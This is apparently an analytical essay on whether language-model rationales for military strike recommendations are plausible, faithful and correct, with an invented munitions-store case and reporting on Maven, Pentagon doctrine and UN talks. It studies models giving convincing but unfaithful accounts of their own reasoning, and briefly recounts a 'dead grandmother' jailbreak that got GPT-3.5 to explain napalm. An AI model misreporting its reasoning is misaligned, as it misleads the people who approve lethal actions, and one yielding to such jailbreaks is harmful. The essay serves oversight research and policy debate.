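# Plausible and faithful machine explanations for lethal recommendations

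## What plausible, faithful and correct mean for a strike recommendation

Armed forces use software to help them choose what to attack. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which give analysis or recommendations to the people who formally make the decision. Such a system can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). Some systems now contain large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. A language model that recommends a target can also explain the recommendation in fluent prose.

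Those written reasons are the model's rationale, which researchers also call a self-explanation. The most important reader is the target approver, the person with authority to accept or reject a recommended target before anyone uses force. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun worry that this person may become a "passive approver" through automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice because of relying on it too much.

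A rationale for a strike recommendation is plausible if it convinces the approver, faithful if it accurately describes what produced the recommendation, and correct if the target is what the model took it for. A rationale can be plausible but unfaithful, or faithful but incorrect. Researchers, lawyers and officers disagree about how much each failure matters, and their disagreement is hard to state without three separate terms.

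### Plausible and faithful

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that their colleagues kept conflating the two. They define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Researchers can therefore measure plausibility by asking readers how convincing they find an explanation, but faithfulness depends on how well the explanation matches the model's computation, whatever readers think of it.

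Their example is a system with an extra component, a generator, that only writes explanations for the main model's decisions. Engineers train the generator on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce explanations like a person's. Nothing in that training ties them to what the main model did.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to language models that explain themselves. They call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". Their definition of faithfulness matches the earlier one, but their definition of plausibility shifts slightly, from conviction to coherence. An argument can be coherent and still fail to convince an experienced imagery analyst. It is simplest to call a rationale plausible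 only if a human reader finds it both coherent and convincing. Plausibility then depends on the reader, and a staff officer and an imagery analyst may well disagree about whether the same paragraph is plausible.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any readable explanation approximates the model's processing and must lose information, so a critic can always find some input where the two diverge. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure instead. One could grade a model on a whole type of task, or grade its explanations for a narrow range of inputs, down to a single case. An approver judging one building needs a grade for that case, because a good average over thousands of nominations does not show whether this rationale is one of the exceptions.

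Both definitions also leave the phrase "reasoning process" undefined. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. A more modest reading is enough for a strike recommendation, where a rationale is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its output. The rationale need not list every influence, but it must include those that decided the recommendation.

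### Correct

"Correct" applies to the recommendation, whatever reasons come with it. A recommendation is correct if it matches the facts. For example, if the model nominates a building as a munitions store, the recommendation is correct if there are munitions in the building.

Faithfulness is independent of correctness, so an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong prediction is still a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg rely on this when they warn researchers against judging faithfulness by comparison with answers that people supplied. They argue that we should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones.

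They also use a thought experiment to separate usefulness from faithfulness. In it, a system supposedly highlights the words its answer depended on, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and perform better at their task. The explanations are more plausible when the answer is correct, yet every one of them is false as a description of the model. The case is artificial, but it shows that even if approvers made better decisions with rationales than without them, that alone would not show that the rationales were faithful.

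An explanation can even more easily be plausible without being correct. Agarwal and colleagues observe that language models imitate the logical structure of good reasoning without any built-in check on whether the content is true. Newer models may make this worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that models which write long chains of reasoning tend to produce more structured and persuasive text, which makes the false parts harder to spot.

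"Correct" here does not cover whether the strike is lawful or wise, or whether the individual statements in a rationale are true. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes how British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could strike a target within international law and a policy adviser consider whether they should. Both questions remain open after everyone has agreed on what is in the building. A rationale may also consist entirely of true statements and still be unfaithful, if those statements played no part in producing the recommendation.

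### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From all the text so far it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Wang and colleagues summarise the result in one line:

T, A = M(x, C)

Here M is the model, x the prompt, C the context (for a targeting model, the file on the building), T the reasoning text and A the answer. T is on the same side of the equation as A because the reasoning text, like the recommendation, is an output of the computation, not a log of it.

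The order in which the model writes the two makes some difference. If the reasons come first, the ordinary rules of probability split the output into two steps:

p(T, A | x, C) = p(T | x, C) × p(A | x, C, T)

The last factor contains T, so the reasons already written can influence the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write intermediate steps before it answers, relies on this influence. So do reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write such steps without a special prompt. But the last factor also contains C, so something in the file can push the model towards an answer directly, without appearing in T.

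If instead the model answers first and explains afterwards, the answer comes from p(A | x, C), which does not include T. An explanation that the model writes on request after the nomination cannot have contributed to the nomination and can at best describe it.

A model might nonetheless learn to describe its own processing, but common training methods do not aim at this. Wang and colleagues describe a prevailing one, the verifiable reward, as a simple function, usually binary, that scores only the outcome. It rewards a right answer whether or not T gives a true account of how the model got there. Another method scores the reasoning step by step, but it checks whether each step is good reasoning without checking whether the step took place.

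The model's training text contains many human justifications, so it can easily produce a typical argument that a site is a munitions store, whether or not the features it cites influenced its recommendation. Fluency is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. This does not prove that rationales are usually unfaithful. Testing that requires experiments, most of which change one part of the input and observe the effect on the answer and the rationale.

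### An invented example: the munitions store

The following case is invented, and it describes no real building, system or strike.

A language model in a decision-support system reads the file on a building. The file contains a facilities-database entry, several years old, that labels the building a "munitions store", along with imagery reports of trucks arriving at night and the transcript of an intercepted call in which a man asks when the next delivery is due. An armed group once kept munitions there, but it left long ago and a grocery wholesaler now rents the building. Nobody updated the label. The model nominates the building as a munitions store because of the label. It would still do so if the imagery reports and the transcript were deleted from the file, but not if the label were.

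In one version, the model writes that repeated night-time vehicle traffic and an intercepted call about a delivery indicate active munitions storage. This rationale is plausible but unfaithful. The traffic and the call are both real, so an approver who checks the imagery and the transcript will find them as described and have no particular reason to open the database entry.

In another version, the model writes that it nominated the building because the database lists it as a munitions store. This explanation is faithful, but the recommendation is still mistaken. An approver who trusts the database may also find the explanation plausible, though one who knows how long old entries stay there will want to check the entry's date.

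Agarwal and colleagues distinguish several forms of self-explanation, but the form matters less than one might hope. A chain of thought would reason from the trucks to the delivery to the munitions. A token-importance explanation would list the words in the file that supposedly counted most. A counterfactual explanation would state what change in the file would have reversed the recommendation. Here the accurate counterfactual, "without the database label I would not have nominated this building", is the most useful sentence the model could write. But the model can just as fluently write, falsely, that it would have dropped the nomination without the trucks.

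The table adds a variant in which the munitions never left, so the label is old but still true. The label drove the recommendation in every row.

| What the model gives as its reason | What is in the building | Plausible? | Faithful? | Correct? | Position of the target approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle traffic and the intercept | Groceries | Yes | No | No | Two genuine observations seem to agree, and nothing points to the old label |
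| The database label | Groceries | Yes, for a reader who trusts the database | Yes | No | The source of the error is in view, but it takes a look at the entry's date to recognise it as one |
| Vehicle traffic and the intercept | Munitions | Yes | No | Yes | Approval leads to a strike on a real store, and the model's dependence on old labels stays hidden |
| The database label | Munitions | Yes, for a reader who trusts the database | Yes | Yes | The approver knows what the recommendation rests on, and the label happens to be true |
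| A complete numerical trace from the label to the output | Either | No | Yes | Either | The account is accurate and unreadable |

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations. The table leaves out rationales that are neither plausible nor faithful, because they give an approver no reason to act and no information about the model. (They can still do damage, if they lead someone to reject a recommendation that was right.)

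An unfaithful rationale for a correct recommendation is the easiest combination to overlook. Anyone who assesses the strike afterwards will find munitions in the rubble and count it a success, but the model will treat the next out-of-date label in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a different combination as possibly the worst. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. The counterpart here is an approver who reads about trucks and a phone call and approves a strike on a grocery warehouse. A faithful rationale would not prevent that strike unless somebody read it and looked up the entry.

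### Language models in the Maven Smart System

The best-known real setting is the Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir built and the US military uses. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, May 2026), Lyngaas reported, citing multiple sources familiar with US operations, that tools such as Claude had sifted satellite data, signals intelligence and other material during the 2026 war with Iran and flagged potential targets for commanders.

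The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It also cites the Guardian, which says the system suggests which weapon to use, based on what is in stock and how well each weapon has worked on comparable targets. According to the Guardian, the software also assesses whether a strike would have a legal basis. This legal evaluation is the closest thing in these accounts to a machine-written rationale, but it doesn't address the evidence that the system has identified a building correctly.

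The Decoder reports separately that the software made hundreds of suggestions and that US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Glavcom's later *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report that also relies on the Washington Post, says the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in those same 24 hours. The Decoder's account is safer to rely on, since a strike on a target does not show that a language model proposed it.

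It is also unclear which part of Maven selects targets. Summers writes that Maven, running Claude, "helped generate and prioritize targets". Claude might weigh the evidence and pick out the building itself, or another component might pick it out and Claude might only write up the result. In the second case, the text would come from the kind of separate generator that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. It would not be a self-explanation, and there would be even less reason to consider it faithful.

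Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in a Palantir video in March. Lyngaas reports that the software identified potential targets and moved them into what Stanley called a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. So a person approves a nominated target before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". The law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions, but Lyngaas notes that it sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

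### The 2026 doctrine and the directive on autonomy

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which US forces determine what to fire at, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but unreleased. Bloomberg News reporters reviewed it, and NDTV carried their June account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

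If a person must approve a strike before it happens, the rationale has to persuade them. If the military moves from approving strikes to monitoring them, a strike goes ahead unless the person monitoring it objects in time, so the rationale only has to avoid alarming them.

The document also cautions the military against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so the two do not contradict each other. But the chapter suggests that the Pentagon does not regard present practice as permanent.

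According to the doctrine, AI may compare target data from several platforms to "corroborate veracity of collected information". In the case of the munitions store, trucks plus an intercept look like corroboration. But if the label has already determined the recommendation and the model then gathers whatever else in the file fits, the agreement between sources is much weaker evidence than it appears. Some targeting experts hope for a different kind of check, in which software compares a proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. This check might well turn up a grocery wholesaler without needing a rationale.

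On 25 June the Pentagon also announced new AI tools for targeting and decision support, meant to shorten the time between gathering intelligence and giving commanders options. The Pentagon said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously either, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the doctrine has changed again since then, because the most recent public edition dates from 2018.

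A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The requirement does not define "appropriate". It concerns the design of weapons and sets no standard for the reasons a decision-support system presents.

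President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a yearly review afterwards. News searches up to 2 December 2026 turned up no report of an updated directive, but one may still exist, particularly as the targeting doctrine changed without an announcement.

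Other evidence is mixed on how firmly the US government holds to human checks. Glavcom reports that a draft agreement under negotiation in Geneva required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike, until the American and Russian delegations got negotiators to delete the requirement in September. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early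 stage.

### What is not public

Lyngaas, The Decoder and Summers do not say whether a target approver who uses Maven sees reasons in the model's own words, and they do not mention any test of whether Maven's explanations are faithful. If approvers do see such reasons, the form would matter a good deal. The screen might show the reasoning text that the model wrote before its recommendation, which could at least have influenced the result. It might show a shortened version of that text, or a justification that the model writes only when someone asks for it. It might also show only a label, a score and links to imagery.

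It is also uncertain whether Claude is still part of the system. The Decoder reports that the Trump administration announced a ban on government use of Anthropic's products hours before the bombing of Iran began, and gave the military six months to phase them out. That period has passed. Anthropic sued, and a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline shown alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). These sources don't establish which model, if any, now does the work Claude did in Maven.

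An American strike in February hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Lyngaas wrote in May that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in the error, and that the Pentagon was investigating.

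## The case for requiring faithful explanations

If software did help select the school in Minab, investigators will want to know what in its data led to that choice, and whoever approved the strike needed to know before approving it. People who want to require faithful explanations argue that a commander who acts on a machine's recommendation also adopts the reasons for it, and cannot answer for reasons that nobody has disclosed.

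Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, made the legal argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He writes about neural networks in general and asks for "explainability", so his argument needs a further step to support requiring faithful rationales.

### Sullivan's argument from targeting law

Sullivan begins with the role of explanations in law generally. A police officer must give evidence and reasoning for an arrest, and an agency must do the same for a new regulation. Reasons matter just as much in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and has more abstract rules. He writes that the lawfulness of a state's action under that law frequently depends on "the veracity of a proffered explanation".

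Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that decision-support software merely assists. From the reported Israeli use of these systems since October 2023, they conclude that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. If so, the software has already made some of the commander's judgements by the time the commander sees the file. This would weaken the objection that the law binds the commander's decision and not the software that comes before it.

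Sullivan then considers three rules. The first, distinction, requires combatants to use reasonable judgement to separate military targets from civilians. He thinks software is most promising here, because it can find patterns in more data than people can read. The rule is hard to apply to civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. A US Navy handbook for commanders says that international law doesn't define direct participation, so combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available at the time. A commander who doesn't know why the system marked a man as a fighter lacks some of those facts, possibly the decisive ones.

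Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage. A computer may estimate the harm well, but the advantage shifts with the course of the war and can't be measured in the same units as the harm. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If a system has already balanced the two and reports only the result, the commander can't tell how much weight it gave to each, and may have lost control of the assessment without noticing.

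This step may support a different conclusion from the one Sullivan wants. If a person has to do the weighing, an accurate account of how a machine did it does not make the result a person's judgement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) makes this argument, warning that over-reliance on computational models can displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality needs. A faithful rationale would still help with smaller things, such as revealing that a casualty estimate assumed a building was empty.

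Sullivan's best argument rests on the third rule, precautions in attack. Commanders must take all feasible measures to spare civilians, which includes verifying that a target is a military objective. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to take "constant care". Sullivan says it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to the determination "and how it was weighed". With those last words he comes close to asking for a faithful explanation, because a list of true facts about a building does not show which of them influenced the system's recommendation. An officer with little time needs to know which fact to check.

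However, he says "difficult", not "unlawful". None of the rules he cites mentions machine explanations, and a commander who confirmed the munitions by other means would have verified the target without one. The argument is strongest when there is no time for a separate inquiry. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey repeat reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. At that pace, the approver knows little about the case beyond what is on the screen.

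Sullivan's account of neural networks also creates a problem for his own side. He describes tracing a prediction back to the data as "functionally impossible", and he quotes a scholar who thinks such models are unintelligible however much mathematics one knows. If this is strictly true, requiring faithful explanations would amount to banning the models. Sullivan stops short of a ban and asks governments to make explainability a priority again. The more modest reading of faithfulness helps him, because an approver doesn't need to trace a recommendation through billions of parameters but does need to know if an old database label determined it.

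### Why a convincing falsehood would not meet the need

In the case of the munitions store, an approver who reads about the trucks and the call makes an honest determination, and checking the imagery only strengthens it. The error can also affect the proportionality assessment. Suppose the model predicts few civilian deaths because a munitions store would have guards rather than the porters and drivers who work at a grocery wholesaler. That estimate depends on the same old label, and the approver has no reason to doubt it.

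Giving no explanation might have been safer, because a careful officer can notice that one is missing and ask about it. The false rationale instead gives the officer a fact that is true but irrelevant to how the model chose the building.

If the legal test is what a commander honestly and reasonably concluded from the facts available at the time, an approver who was misled by a convincing rationale may have broken no rule. The strike on the wholesaler would then be a lawful mistake. Supporters of faithfulness can fairly say that this defeats the purpose of the rules. But it also suggests that existing law doesn't require faithful rationales, so armed forces would probably have to require them in their own policies and contracts.

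### The comparison with medicine

Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar position without relying on legal arguments. They argue that the right balance between plausibility and faithfulness depends on the use. A student who asks a model for the value of 5! is better off seeing the textbook multiplication, even if the model simply recalled the answer. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis needs to know what the model based it on, even if the explanation is hard to read or seems odd.

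Their clinical example is a model tuned on old medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. These fit the physician's medical knowledge, so the physician accepts the prediction without looking further. But the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. If the explanation had listed the weekday, the physician would have seen the problem at once.

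The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates how the harm would happen but gives no evidence of how often it does. Expertise may not protect the reader, since the physician trusts the rationale because it matches what physicians know. An experienced targeting officer who has seen real munitions stores resupplied at night is in the same position.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that a model's stated reasons can fail to predict its later behaviour. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, refused to explain how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. It then complied when a user put the same request inside a story about a dead grandmother. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the word "napalm" was not the real reason for the refusal. That goes a little too far, because the word may have counted both times and the story may have outweighed it. Still, anyone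 who used the first explanation to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong about the second request.

They name healthcare, finance and law as the fields where faithfulness is indispensable, and don't discuss war. The stakes are high in war too, but a bad reason can be harder to recognise. Any physician knows that weekdays don't cause epilepsy, but an approver can't dismiss an old database label so quickly. The medical example therefore makes faithful explanations seem more useful than they may be in targeting.

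### Finding the fault after a strike

Investigators have more time than the approver had. In the wholesaler case, investigators who were given the false rationale would re-examine the imagery and the intercept. They might raise the standard of proof for night-time traffic and leave the actual fault in place. If they had the faithful rationale, they would check the database, correct the entry, and could look for other nominations that rest on entries of the same age.

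Assigning blame requires the same information. The fault may lie with the people who stopped updating the database, with developers who let a nomination rest on a single label, or with an approver who had reason to check the date and didn't. If the file shows only trucks and a phone call, all of them seem to have acted sensibly.

The need for such inquiries has already arisen. Lyngaas reports that some Democrats in Congress have pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault in Minab. At a congressional commission hearing in September, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said policymakers should ask whether they can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports his warning that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came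 about. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians.

Part of that limit comes from staffing and funding rather than from the explanations themselves, since a faithful rationale is of little use without people to read it. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025. Military Times reports that the department's inspector general found that funding had ended for the platform that managed data on civilian harm.

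Investigators could also manage without a faithful rationale if they had the original file and the exact version of the model. They could delete the label, run the model again and see whether the nomination disappeared. A delegate from Utrecht University proposed something similar at UN talks on autonomous weapons, asking states to keep operational logs good enough to "recount and review the functioning" of a system, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The needs of investigators are therefore at least as strong a reason to require good records as to require faithful rationales. A faithful rationale would still show investigators where to start, which matters when a file holds thousands of items.

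### People invent reasons too

Human analysts also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, and they aren't banned for it. Molly Kovite, a US Army reserve lawyer who also advised the American Red Cross, collected the evidence in *I, Black Box* (2019). She describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed a chicken foot to his left hemisphere, which handles most language, and a snow shovel to his right. When they asked what he had seen, he pointed to the foot with one hand and the shovel with the other. His left hemisphere had no information about the shovel, but when asked why he had pointed to both, he answered that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

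People with intact brains also give false explanations for their choices. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but they said they chose it because of the box or because their mothers used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to justify the choice. They noticed only a quarter of the swaps and otherwise explained a choice they had not made.

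Kovite hopes that machines will give truer accounts of their decisions than people do, and so be easier to correct. Her essay undermines the assumption that people in control already give true reasons for their decisions, but it supports asking machines for them. She wrote before anyone put chatbots into targeting software, and thought a machine was unlikely to use circular reasoning. That confidence looks misplaced for a language model that learned to justify itself from human writing.

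Kovite's evidence also has limits. Choosing detergents or photographs is low-stakes, and the surgical patient is an extreme case. She reports that people can identify what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and they believe it could have mattered. A database entry reading "munitions store" meets both conditions, so a human analyst who relied on it would quite likely say so.

Defenders of human judgement reply that one can question an analyst, but the answer may be circular. In Kovite's account of the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, a member of the gunship's crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile, which assumed what was in doubt. The strike killed about 40 civilians. An officer who questions a chatbot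 can get an equally circular answer.

Questioning works better when it brings out evidence. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false, partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. Kovite suspects that Petrov's "funny feeling" influenced him more than any reason he gave, but a superior could have checked the radar regardless. The ability to check reasons in this way explains why armies can live with human confabulation, but it is a different standard from faithfulness.

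A second reply is that an analyst has a track record, but this is a weak reply because a good record is a reason to trust someone's recommendations and doesn't make their explanations true. A model has one too, and engineers can test it on far more past cases than any analyst will ever handle. The human record may carry over better to new conditions. Chapa warned that small changes in input can produce very different outputs from statistical systems, and war changes the inputs constantly.

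A stronger reply is that an analyst is accountable for the judgement. A commander can discipline an analyst who invents a source, and a court can try one, but nobody can punish a model. Someone who approves a machine's recommendation therefore bears more of the responsibility than someone who approves an analyst's, and has a better claim to know the basis for it. But accountability also gives people a motive to improve their story afterwards, and Kovite notes that we favour explanations that make us look good.

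Scale is another difference. A model's hidden habit can recur in every headquarters that runs it, whereas an analyst's affects only the cases he or she handles. If the system is widely used, I would give this more weight than any of the other differences.

### What lawyers, the Red Cross and governments ask for

Official texts have referred to explainability intermittently. Sullivan recalls that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016, and that NATO's first AI strategy listed "Explainability and Traceability" as a principle. But the revised NATO strategy set no goals for explainability, and the US-led political declaration of 2023 on military AI left the word out.

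The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons had not adopted a requirement for faithful explanations by the end of 2025. Its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and effective ways to investigate incidents. By the group's session in late August and early September 2026, a newer draft included the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Mexico, Peru and Spain supported them. Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because the words have separate technical meanings.

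In the United Nations transcript, the British delegate describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct the "data lineage, and decision logic" behind an output. A false rationale could hardly meet that definition. But she proposed dropping the word and keeping only "explainable", which on its own leaves open whether the explanation must be true. The group's chair later said in a United Nations (2026) transcript that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The agreed text was still unpublished when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared. In any case, the 2025 draft covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes systems that only recommend targets to a person.

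Legal scholars and campaigners who write about decision support mostly ask for things other than faithful explanations. Shoker and Dorsey want states to show "in a way that is explainable and verifiable" that their use of these tools is lawful. A government would then be explaining its own conduct, and they propose testing before deployment, independent oversight and public transparency as remedies. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that opaque systems erode a decision-maker's capacity to apply the law. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) asks for "legal discipline, transparency and human judgment". A fluent but unfaithful rationale could pass for transparency under any of these formulations unless someone tested it.

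The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closest to asking for faithfulness. In April 2025, its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* recommended that developers let users of decision-support systems understand "the causal link between inputs and outputs" and show them how much weight the system gives to its underlying datasets and how current those are. In the munitions case, that would mean telling the approver that the label caused the nomination and that the entry was years old. The recommendation is preliminary and not binding. It concerns how the system functions and does not mention reasons that a model writes about itself. The ICRC also tells users to cross-check every output against all other intelligence reasonably available.

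## Three alternatives to requiring faithfulness

Approvers who follow the Red Cross's advice and cross-check every output may need something else more than a faithful explanation. One proposal is to rely on testing and training, and another is to give approvers evidence they can check. One could also defend explanations simply because they stop people from rejecting good advice.

### Tested reliability

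In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or work out why it failed. He doesn't oppose explainable AI, but he thinks the people who use a system in war need to predict what it will do, and that they can learn to do this without knowing how it produces its outputs.

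Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can know the dog's reasons, but its handler has trained with it for a long time and knows when it will behave well, when it will misbehave, and which situations make it unpredictable. An animal psychologist who can explain what drives dogs in general might still predict this dog's behaviour less well than its handler. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy, but written instructions for recognising them would hardly help a stranger who has never seen how Buddy normally sniffs. He therefore wants armed forces to train people as "handlers" of AI systems rather than "users", with each handler responsible for a particular system and ideally working with it from its training onwards.

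Much of his paper concerns autonomous weapons that operate with nobody watching, so nobody would read an explanation during the mission. Target approval is closer to the systems he describes as having a human "in the loop", and he gives separate reasons for these. A short explanation will probably omit some of the subtle factors behind a recommendation, while a full one may require more time and technical knowledge than a combatant has. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced two heatmaps for one picture of a dog. The maps looked almost the same, though one supposedly showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. Someone who has seen a system do well and come to read its explanations as justifications may not notice when an explanation is worthless.

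Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box". Commanders might assume that anyone can operate an explainable system, or that training on one such system prepares people for the next. They might then cut the training that would have prevented mistakes.

Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14. Wood points out that nothing about the ship's Aegis combat system was opaque in principle. He attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between the crew, the system and other units, and quotes an assessment that overconfidence in the system and a poor interface were to blame. The example only partly supports his argument, because poor interfaces often fail to show people what a reading is based on.

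On Wood's view, a person approving a strike would rely on the system's record and on knowing how it tends to behave. But a record describes a class of cases. Suppose engineers check 1,000 past nominations and find that 950 were correct. Of the 50 errors, 30 were among the 100 nominations whose files contained an old database entry, and only 20 were among the other 900. An approver who reads "95% accurate" has the wrong figure for the grocery warehouse, because the system was right only 70% of the time on files like that one, and even that rate doesn't establish what is in the building.

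A system's record may also stop applying when conditions change. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives civilian examples. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia. For armed forces, test data are also scarce and skewed because enemies hide their most valuable equipment and practise deception. Wood himself accepts that no training can cover every scenario and that these systems will sometimes surprise their handlers.

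A supporter of testing can answer that this calls for more and narrower tests. Probasco and colleagues want developers to test systems under different operating conditions and tell users where the systems perform badly. They also want operators to pass examinations, and units to be certified frequently or continuously while they log how the system performs. Commanders should be able to withdraw the system when conditions change. In the invented test above, engineers could sort the nominations by the age of the database entries and find the weak group without asking the model for reasons. Handlers could then learn to distrust files with old entries.

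This is a good answer for weaknesses that somebody has thought to test, but not for others. It also assumes that the training and oversight continue under the pressure of war. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel's targeting systems operated under extensive oversight before October 2023 and that the policy changed after that, with one source saying "We didn't go through them one by one". But under the same pressure, operators would also leave a faithful rationale unread, so this is no reason to prefer explanations to testing.

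### Checkable evidence

Many experiments gave people an AI's advice along with an explanation, and most found that the explanation did not lead to better decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld write that whether it accurately describes the AI's processing is "largely irrelevant" to a single decision.

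Their standard of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Their favourite example is a maze. The software draws a route to the exit, and the person follows the line to see whether it crosses a wall. This check is quick, whereas finding a route takes a long search. The same is true of NP-complete problems, where checking a proposed solution is fast but finding one probably takes exponential time.

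A little arithmetic shows why checking is so valuable. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right and *h* the share that the person gets right alone. If the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct, and otherwise solves the problem without help, the pair's expected accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × h

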